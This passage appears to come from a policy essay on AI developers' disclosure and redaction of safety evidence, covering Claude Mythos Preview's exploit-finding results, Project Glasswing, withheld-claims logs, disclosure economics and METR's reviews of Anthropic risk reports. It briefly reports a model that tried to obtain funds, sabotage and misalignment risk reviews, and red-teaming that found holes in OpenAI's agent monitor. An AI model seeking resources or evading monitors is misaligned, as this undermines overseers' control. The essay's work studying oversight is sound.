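The test has two weaknesses. Harmless details can be dangerous in combination, so someone has to review the finished document as well as its parts. The developer also applies the test to its own results, so it may be tempted to call an embarrassing result hazardous. To withhold an item, it should at least have to name the harm, explain why it can't publish a vaguer statement instead, and record that the item was withheld.

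In close cases, a developer should usually delay publication, because it can publish something later but can't take it back once it's public. The delay needs an end date, or it becomes permanent by default.

### The Claude Mythos Preview release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before other companies developed similar models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the biggest worry was the model's ability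 to turn flaws into working components and combine them into complete attacks.

Anthropic restricted the model but published a lot about it. The system card was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Carlini and colleagues reported results from a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 had never taken full control of a target.

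They also explained several flaws in full, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let anyone crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

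More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and Anthropic kept their details secret. One was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's. Carlini and colleagues didn't name the product, but wrote that the flaw let a customer's program write to memory outside its own area, and that the model had failed to build a working exploit for it. This told readers roughly how serious the flaw was without telling attackers where to find it. Anthropic promised to publish such details within 135 days of reporting each flaw, and posted cryptographic fingerprints of the details so that readers could later check that it hadn't altered them.

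The main outside evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

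AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, also called Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

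### Danger as publicity

Critics suspected that Anthropic was using the model's danger to advertise it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Mashable that the announcement used "purposely vague language that clearly obscures evidence," and questioned whether the company was trying to attract investment. She also argued that Anthropic could present withholding the model as a public service when doing so kept experts from checking the claims. Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, wrote that "we were played". He objected that one test was run with sandboxing turned off, a protection that real attackers would have to defeat, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

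Other critics tried to reproduce the findings with cheaper models. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* describes an experiment by Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert, in which all eight existing models he tried found a flaw that Anthropic had highlighted in the FreeBSD operating system. But Fort already knew which flaw to look for, and recognizing a flaw in code that someone has singled out is easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Marcus acknowledges that such tests used "a simplified preparation". The experiment still matters for the item-by-item test, because restricting Mythos Preview keeps less from attackers if free models can do part of the work.

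The most useful criticism was that Anthropic hadn't said how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier with David Lie, called the published examples a "highlight reel" for that reason. Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that doesn't give the rate of false alarms in its unfiltered output. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much skilled help the model needs, and publishing it would barely help attackers. By the test above, Anthropic should have published it as soon as it had a reliable figure.

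Six weeks later, Anthropic published a partial answer in its May 22 *Project Glasswing* update (2026), which gives results for 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model often overrated severity. The rate for its unfiltered output remained unknown.

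OpenAI had faced similar suspicion in 2019, when it held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model over fears of misuse and then released it nine months later. Anthropic moved faster, releasing Claude Fable 5 eighteen days after it wrote in the May update that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the first of its kind to be generally available. Anthropic had always said that a wider release would depend on better safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. An outsider still couldn't easily tell whether the safeguards had improved that much in under three weeks or the company had become more willing to take the risk.

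An announcement can be good publicity and also true. AISI had no model to sell, and its results support the claim that Mythos Preview was considerably better at hacking than earlier models. They don't show that the restriction was necessary. Schneier and Lie considered the restriction evidence that Anthropic was serious, but wanted mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and independent audits. Schneier was harsher in his later *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, which calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and the company's refusal to release details "a big problem". A developer could answer much of this criticism by publishing figures that make its model look less impressive, such as false alarms, failed attempts and the scores of cheaper models on the same task.

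### What the delay achieved

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later said that the restricted release had given defenders "a window of time". AI Frontiers had suggested something similar in August 2025, calling the months before a model's release a possible "adaptation buffer" in which security firms could fix flaws.

It's hard to say how well defenders used the time. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) covers only open-source software. By November 2, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including some that nobody had reviewed. It knew of patches for 629 of these, or about 12%.

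The security company VulnCheck is much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, compared that number with all 37,966 findings, and called the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because most of those findings were candidates that no maintainer had yet heard about. Cornelißen adds in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made in their own products.

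VulnCheck is more convincing on the quality of the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The 94.2% figure also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so Anthropic can count a flaw as real even if it isn't worth a maintainer's time.

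Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company's reviewers couldn't keep up with the findings its models produced, and by May some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Secrecy may have worked, or few of the flaws may have been useful to attackers in the first place.

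### Coordinated disclosure of capabilities

Anthropic decided by itself who would get the early warning. Schneier and Lie objected that a private company was choosing which critical systems to defend first, and that its 50 or so partners couldn't replace specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), would have given much of that job to the government. It adapted the way security researchers report software flaws. A "dual-use" capability here is one that could seriously threaten public safety but may also be useful for defense. Anyone who finds one in a model, whether a developer or an outside researcher, would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for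 the danger in question, who would prepare a response before the public finds out.

If a developer discovered that its model was good at hacking, the company and the government could protect critical infrastructure before the model was released. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and wanted agencies to take charge of particular risks. Developers would set up a way for outside researchers to report a model's abilities and keep plans for responding to them.

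This is a good compromise between publishing and sealing, but it suits software flaws better than an ability to help design pathogens. A software flaw usually has a maintainer who can fix it, and the pathogen ability has no equivalent. In O'Brien and colleagues' biological example, the government tracks improvements in a design tool and gradually develops countermeasures, which could take far longer than 90 days. Vague definitions could also lead companies to report too much for fear of liability and overwhelm the coordinator with paperwork. Open-source maintainers' experience in 2026 makes that worry more credible.

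The US government doesn't appear to have set up such a coordinator. The reporting rules that O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some government institutes test models confidentially before release, but that gives early warning mainly to the testers.

Project Glasswing, with Anthropic as both finder and coordinator, is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. Anthropic also discussed the model's abilities with US officials. By June 2026 the project had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In October Anthropic moved the existing members into an expanded program with three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to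 this kind of work.

A public disclosure could support the process of warning defenders about a model's hacking ability, even without a government coordinator. The developer would state that it had warned them, when it did so, what kinds of organization it told, and when it expects to publish more. These details would not show an attacker how to break into anything, and organizations that the developer had left out would know to ask for access.

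## Recording what has been held back

The held-back claims field would log what a developer has decided not to publish, with an entry for each item or group of similar items. The developer also has to decide how much each entry tells readers, within limits that depend on the kind of withholding.

### Four kinds of withholding

- Sealed evidence: the developer publishes a claim but not the evidence for it. Anthropic published its verdict on Opus 5.5 and novel weapons, but not the conversations that its experts scored.
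- Vaguer claim: the developer publishes a less specific version of what it found. Anthropic's researchers described a flaw in a virtual machine monitor without naming the product.
- Admitted gap: the developer withholds the claim but acknowledges that it exists, as Anthropic did with the appendix to its February 2026 risk report titled "[Appendix redacted]".
- Unadmitted gap: the developer doesn't reveal that it has withheld anything.

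Readers may learn little from an acknowledgment that material was withheld, as with Anthropic's redacted appendix. The contents list places it between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, which might suggest a security topic, but readers can only guess. Anthropic could probably have safely given the subject in one word, such as "security" or "biology".

An item can move from one kind to another. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was presumably an unadmitted gap until the company disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report, which Axios covered in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed test results. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, and 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of whether models could substitute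 for the company's researchers. He could think of several good reasons for not releasing it, such as that it might be highly specialized for internal work or too dangerous. The developer would record in a log entry which reason applied.

Gaps that a developer doesn't admit to are the hardest for readers to deal with, because readers can't ask about something they have never heard of. A developer sometimes has a good reason not to admit a gap. The law may forbid it to acknowledge certain work, or even saying that it has found a flaw in a particular product may tell attackers where to look. US government agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which is called a Glomar response.

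A log can't list items whose existence is secret, but the developer could give the number of unlisted items and name an outside reviewer who has the full list. If even the number is sensitive, the developer could avoid revealing anything about a particular model by printing the same sentence in every disclosure: "This log may omit items whose existence we cannot acknowledge; our reviewer holds the complete version."

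### What a log entry should contain

American courts already use something like this log. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a government agency that withholds records in a freedom-of-information lawsuit has generally had to give the court a list of what it withheld, with a justification for each item. A developer's log would have six fields. The entry in the table is invented.

| Field | What the developer states | Example |
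|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the item is, as specifically as is safe | Records of 14 conversations in which biologists tried to plan an attack with the model's help |
| Reason | The harm that publication could cause, and why a vaguer version wouldn't do | Could help attackers; a shortened version would still show which approach worked |
| Decision | Who decided, and when | Head of biosecurity, September 3 |
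| Seen by | Who has read the full item, inside and outside the company | Twelve staff and one government institute |
| Effect on the conclusion | Whether the item supports the published verdict or weakens it | The verdict of "not ruled out" rests partly on these records |
| Next review | The date or event that will make the developer reconsider | March 3, or sooner if a public source describes the same steps |

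The decision field should give the decision-maker's role, so that readers can see whether that person had a commercial interest in the outcome. A head of product sales who withholds an unflattering result deserves more suspicion than a risk officer who does the same. Many companies may not have such an officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on several criteria, including whether they described a dedicated executive risk officer. On that criterion, Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25%, and the median was zero.

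The effect on the conclusion is the most useful field and the easiest to fill in badly, because a developer will be tempted to write "none" every time. Readers need to know whether a withheld item supports the verdict or counts against it. It may be the main support, in which case the published evidence alone doesn't justify the verdict. Or it may count against the verdict, and the developer may have decided that other evidence outweighs it. If the item would overturn the verdict, the developer has to change the verdict as well as log the item.

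The date of the next review should depend on the reason for withholding the information. An unpatched flaw might stay secret for weeks and a training method for a year or two. A virus design might stay secret indefinitely, but the developer should still check from time to time whether its reasons hold. Anthropic could conveniently do this when it writes a new risk report, which its policy requires every three to six months.

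The log can be short. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that its reviewers read a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that the public version lacks, so five entries would have been enough. For a system card of several hundred pages, a developer could group all the withheld questions from one test into a single entry and state how many there are.

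### The companies' redaction rules

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to keep redactions in its risk reports to a minimum. The grounds it lists for redacting are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, and the legal duties include contracts with other organizations. Anthropic could therefore create a reason to redact information by signing a confidentiality agreement, though nothing in the policy suggests that it intends to do so.

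Anthropic also promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version and to try to justify each one briefly, although it expects many justifications to be "very high-level". This rules out cutting text from a finished report without marking the place, but it doesn't cover information that staff leave out of the draft because they expect someone to redact it. The policy partly addresses this gap by listing what each report must contain, including the capability and alignment tests of every model it covers, with the results.

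At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, and all staff with regular security clearance get a version with few redactions. These readers could notice if a public report left out something important, and they can submit concerns anonymously. They are a useful check, but they work for the company, and the public doesn't learn what they thought.

Anthropic also requires a full external review of a report, but only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who had read only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. A heavily redacted report about biological weapons wouldn't require a review on that ground alone. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust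 (a body that oversees the company) decide whether a report is significantly redacted. The trust can also request a review of any report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

Outside reviewers would comment on both the report and its redactions, including whether any redaction was material to a point on which they disagreed with Anthropic. That is narrower than the log entry, which covers a redaction's effect on the conclusion. A reviewer might agree with a verdict only because of a redacted passage, and readers of the public version would need to know that too.

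Anthropic's practice in sharing redacted text has varied. For its 2025 pilot report, it gave METR all the redacted text. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, it promised the text to "some external reviewers". In all three cases, it asked those who saw the text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic's rules on redaction have also changed. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the policy changes since the previous report, in a section of less than a page. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison alongside each recent version of the policy, so readers can trace changes in wording. Version 3.4 was still current on December 2.

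OpenAI gives itself more freedom. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it can redact or summarize its published results and safeguards where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The framework lists what OpenAI will publish for major releases, including the scope of its testing, the results in each category of danger and its reasons for going ahead, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to marking or explaining each redaction. Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2025, dealt mainly with telling governments and had no comparable rule for marking redactions in public documents. If a model reached a critical capability level and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with, it would aim to inform the authorities, subject to confidentiality. California now requires large developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents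 its law covers, regardless of their own policies.

None of the three companies sets out in advance exactly what it will withhold. Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness throughout the frameworks they studied. They criticized phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or judge whether it has kept its word. The words "where necessary" in a redaction rule have the same effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate Anthropic's current policy, and they measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

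A developer that has already seen its results can choose disclosure criteria to fit them, so it should publish two lists before testing a model. One would cover what it will always disclose, such as capability classes and safeguard failures it has fixed, and the other what it expects to withhold, such as working exploits. It could still make exceptions, but it would have to mark them as exceptions in the log. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. Borrowing would help with redactions too, since OpenAI's list of required contents would work well with Anthropic's promise to mark each redaction.

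### What readers can infer from silence

Even with good rules, some companies will say nothing about some subjects. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why customers might treat silence as bad news. Suppose sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free, but can't lie. Those with the best products will publish the proof. Buyers then know that silent sellers don't have the best products and think less of them, so the best of the remaining sellers gain by publishing too. This continues until only sellers with the worst possible product have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

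Disclosure usually has some drawback for the seller, such as letting competitors learn from it. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that some sellers with decent products will therefore stay silent, so buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

To see how this works for AI developers, imagine that each model has a level of safety between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Only the developer knows the level. Publishing proof of it costs the developer an amount c, measured on the same scale, and the developer wants readers to rate its model as highly as possible. Suppose that developers above some level t publish and the others stay silent. Readers will rate every silent developer's model at the average for the group, which is t/2. A developer exactly at t does equally well either way:

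t − c = t/2

This gives t = 2c. If publishing is free, t is 0 and every developer publishes, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. If the cost is 0.1, developers with models below 0.2 stay silent and readers rate those models at 0.1. That rating is right on average, but too low for a model at 0.19 and too high for one at 0.01. If the cost is 0.3, 60% of developers stay silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, publishing isn't worthwhile for any developer, so readers learn nothing from silence.

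### Where the model fails for AI

Readers of system cards don't know the cost of publishing. Suppose they believe it is 0.1, and so rate silent developers' models at 0.1, when the cost is actually 0.3. Developers will publish only if their model's level minus 0.3 is more than 0.1, so those below 0.4 stay silent. The silent group's true average is 0.2, so readers rate these models too low. If readers instead believe the cost is 0.3 when it is actually 0.1, developers below 0.4 again stay silent, but readers rate their models at 0.3, which is too high. Developers therefore benefit from exaggerating the cost of publishing.

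The cost may also rise with the model's capability, because a more capable model's answers would help attackers more. If the cost were 0.1 for an ordinary model and 0.3 for a highly capable one, and readers knew which was which, the ordinary model's developer would publish at any level above 0.2 and the highly capable model's developer only above 0.6. Readers would get the least evidence about the models that worried them most, and would have to be more lenient about silence in those cases. This is a strong reason to publish the capability class even when all the evidence for it is sealed, since readers can't interpret the silence without it.

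The formula includes only the developer's own costs, but the harm from publishing a virus design would fall mostly on other people. A developer that cared only about its ratings would publish the design if it made the model look good, and readers who treated all silence as bad news would punish a responsible developer for withholding it. The developer does bear the cost of revealing trade secrets, so it may withhold them even when the public would gain more from publication than the company would lose.

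Readers may also not know whether the developer has any evidence to publish. Ronald Dye, another accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this uncertainty can protect sellers with bad news. Suppose that publishing is free and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a quarter of developers never ran the test and readers can't tell which ones. The others will stay silent if they score below 1/3. Half of all developers will then be silent, and half of those will have no result to hide. The untested models average 1/2 and the hidden results average 1/6, so readers rate every silent developer's model at 1/3. If developers had to state whether they had run the test, those hiding results would lose this protection. That statement therefore tells readers much more than silence does, even if the developer reveals nothing else.

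Silence about a safeguard is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the safeguard worked, that the developer hasn't noticed a failure, or that the developer is hiding one. According to The Next Web, the lapse in Anthropic's biology filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in August, and until then outsiders had little chance of telling which explanation applied.

Direct questions can make a company's silence easier to interpret. In its second letter to Anthropic, Casar's office listed the questions the company had not fully answered. These included whether anyone had warned Anthropic that it was at risk of such incidents, how one of its models had tried to obtain funds, and how close the model had come to succeeding. Anthropic may have had good reasons for not answering fully, but readers of the letter can see what information is missing.

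Disclosing some bad news can make a company's silence on other matters look more innocent. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after the August report because it had revealed alarming things it didn't have to, provided the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Candor about several failures is some evidence of honesty, but a company could also admit to moderate failures to make readers less likely to suspect a serious one.

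### What a stated reason adds

Developers often give a reason for withholding information. When graders for the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked Anthropic for the five largest public sources of its training data, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows a score of 0 for that answer, so Anthropic got no credit for acknowledging that it had withheld the sources.

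If nobody can check a developer's reason for withholding evidence, readers learn little from it beyond the fact that evidence was withheld. If readers thought better of developers for citing security, every developer withholding evidence would cite it, including those hiding poor results, and readers would learn nothing from it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI, raises a similar concern about risk reports in general. It welcomes them as an aid to transparency but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

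An outside reviewer who sees the withheld item can solve much of this problem. METR has begun to publish statements about redactions with its reviews, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) includes one. For a log entry, the reviewer would have to check both the reason for withholding the item and the effect on the conclusion. Checking the reason alone isn't enough, because a good reason for secrecy can also be evidence of a dangerous capability, as when a model's answers about viruses are too dangerous to publish.

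Readers can check some log entries themselves once the developer publishes what it held back. When a developer publishes a flaw after it has been patched, or a training method after rivals have caught up, anyone can compare the item with its log entry. A developer that had written misleading entries would lose credibility. A virus design may never be safe to publish, so readers would have to rely on the reviewer indefinitely.

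## Having outside reviewers check secret evidence

An outside reviewer vouching for evidence the public may never see needs access to the model, information about it, enough time, independence from the company, and the right to publish. Lacking any one of these can make the others much less useful. For example, if a reviewer reads every internal record but needs the company's permission to publish, readers may hear only good news. A finding of "no problems" also means little if the reviewer had only two days with the model, even with the freedom to publish anything.

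### Levels of access and assurance

Jacob Charnock and co-authors covered the first three needs in a January 2026 paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat model access, model information and the time allowed separately, and combine model access and model information into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
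|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the reviewer sends prompts and reads the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the reviewer gets part of what lies behind the answers, such as the model's written reasoning | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: the reviewer can examine the model's weights and internal activity | Comprehensive |

More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which a reviewer misses an ability the model has. A reviewer with AL1 access who gets a refusal may not know whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard is hiding it. Someone who can turn off the safeguard or look inside the model has a better chance of finding out. But white-box access gives more people a chance to leak the weights, and it takes more of the company's staff time.

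The three access levels suit tests of dangerous capabilities better than they suit other reviews. When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, it saw a lot of internal data but never used the unreleased models, so its access matched none of the levels. The disclosure should therefore describe each kind of access separately.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and co-authors and also from January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels that rate how much confidence a review can justify. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

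Good access doesn't guarantee high assurance, because a reviewer who sees very sensitive records may still depend on the company to hand over all the relevant ones. Findings also go out of date. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That exercise can't show whether OpenAI later fixed all of these vulnerabilities or introduced others.

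METR has been careful about the word "audit". In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. Its work has grown since then, but "outside review" is still the safer description.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For the review, it gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other internal material, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews.

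In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and the other received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version's content, and promised a new review if any changes materially affected its opinions. Otherwise, readers could have applied METR's verdict to a text it hadn't assessed. An outside review should identify the document version as carefully as it identifies the model.

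METR also used its own evidence for that review. It had measured Opus 4.6's "time horizon", which expresses a model's ability as the length of the software tasks it can complete, and had preliminary results from several unreleased tests. Such evidence is especially useful because the company can't select it.

METR's next review was much more critical. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people judge such things. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By November, METR was reporting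 roughly this kind of speedup.

The February report also relied on internal tests, an internal survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report. A company can therefore keep evidence from the public without a reviewer assessing that decision, if the omission isn't labeled a redaction.

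On October 20, METR published a review of another section of the August report, the one on misaligned models. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

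Although Anthropic didn't use its veto, readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher review. If several reviewers had worked under the same terms, the published reviews might be only the ones the company was willing to allow. A reviewer could reduce this problem by announcing each review before starting it, so that readers would notice if one was never published.

Five days before that review appeared, Reuters reported that Anthropic was granting METR employee-level access to its models. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced the change, and they expected different terms in future.

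### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

By then, METR had spent nine weeks on a much larger project at Anthropic, studying whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. METR published the results on November 5.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also provided results on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

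Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. It had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Because METR reported this, readers know that the assessment doesn't support any claim about that division.

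METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the uncertainty was high and that it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

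Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' were. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, and that better scores on tasks with clear answers might not mean equal progress on messier work.

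Adding more recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which few outsiders could have reconstructed.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck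 to further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without METR's agreement. The assessment reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

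METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items that METR saw but couldn't describe publicly: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can examine the reasoning behind the 1.9 estimate fairly well because METR published its analysis of AECI, but they can't see why METR settled on "about twice" when other analyses gave 1.1 or 1.4. The 80% figure is even harder to assess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, as Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project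 or see the unredacted report.

Outsiders have to fill these gaps with assumptions. Cotra tried to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. In her model, capability depends on training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of past growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate while compute grew as before. Cotra allows for other splits and uses a range of two to three times.

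She then assumes that algorithmic progress, P, depends equally on researchers' labor, L, and the computing power available for experiments, K:

P = √(L × K)

If K stays the same, doubling P takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the present figure may be around ten, close to the roughly twelvefold speedup Anthropic staff informally report. But her answer depends heavily on the assumed split between labor and computing power. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would probably have given her a better starting point.

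Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. The redacted material shouldn't count as proof for either side.

### Redaction summaries

METR began the assessment with a redaction summary, in which an outside reviewer publicly states whether the company removed material and whether that material mattered to the conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic guaranteed it the right to disclose both facts. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence.

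Redaction summaries also make it easier to compare reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. METR tested the models and could read their written reasoning. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's collection of METR's posts about the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

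| | Pilot with four companies | October 20 review | November 5 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | METR tested internal models | METR ran no tests | METR did not use unreleased models |
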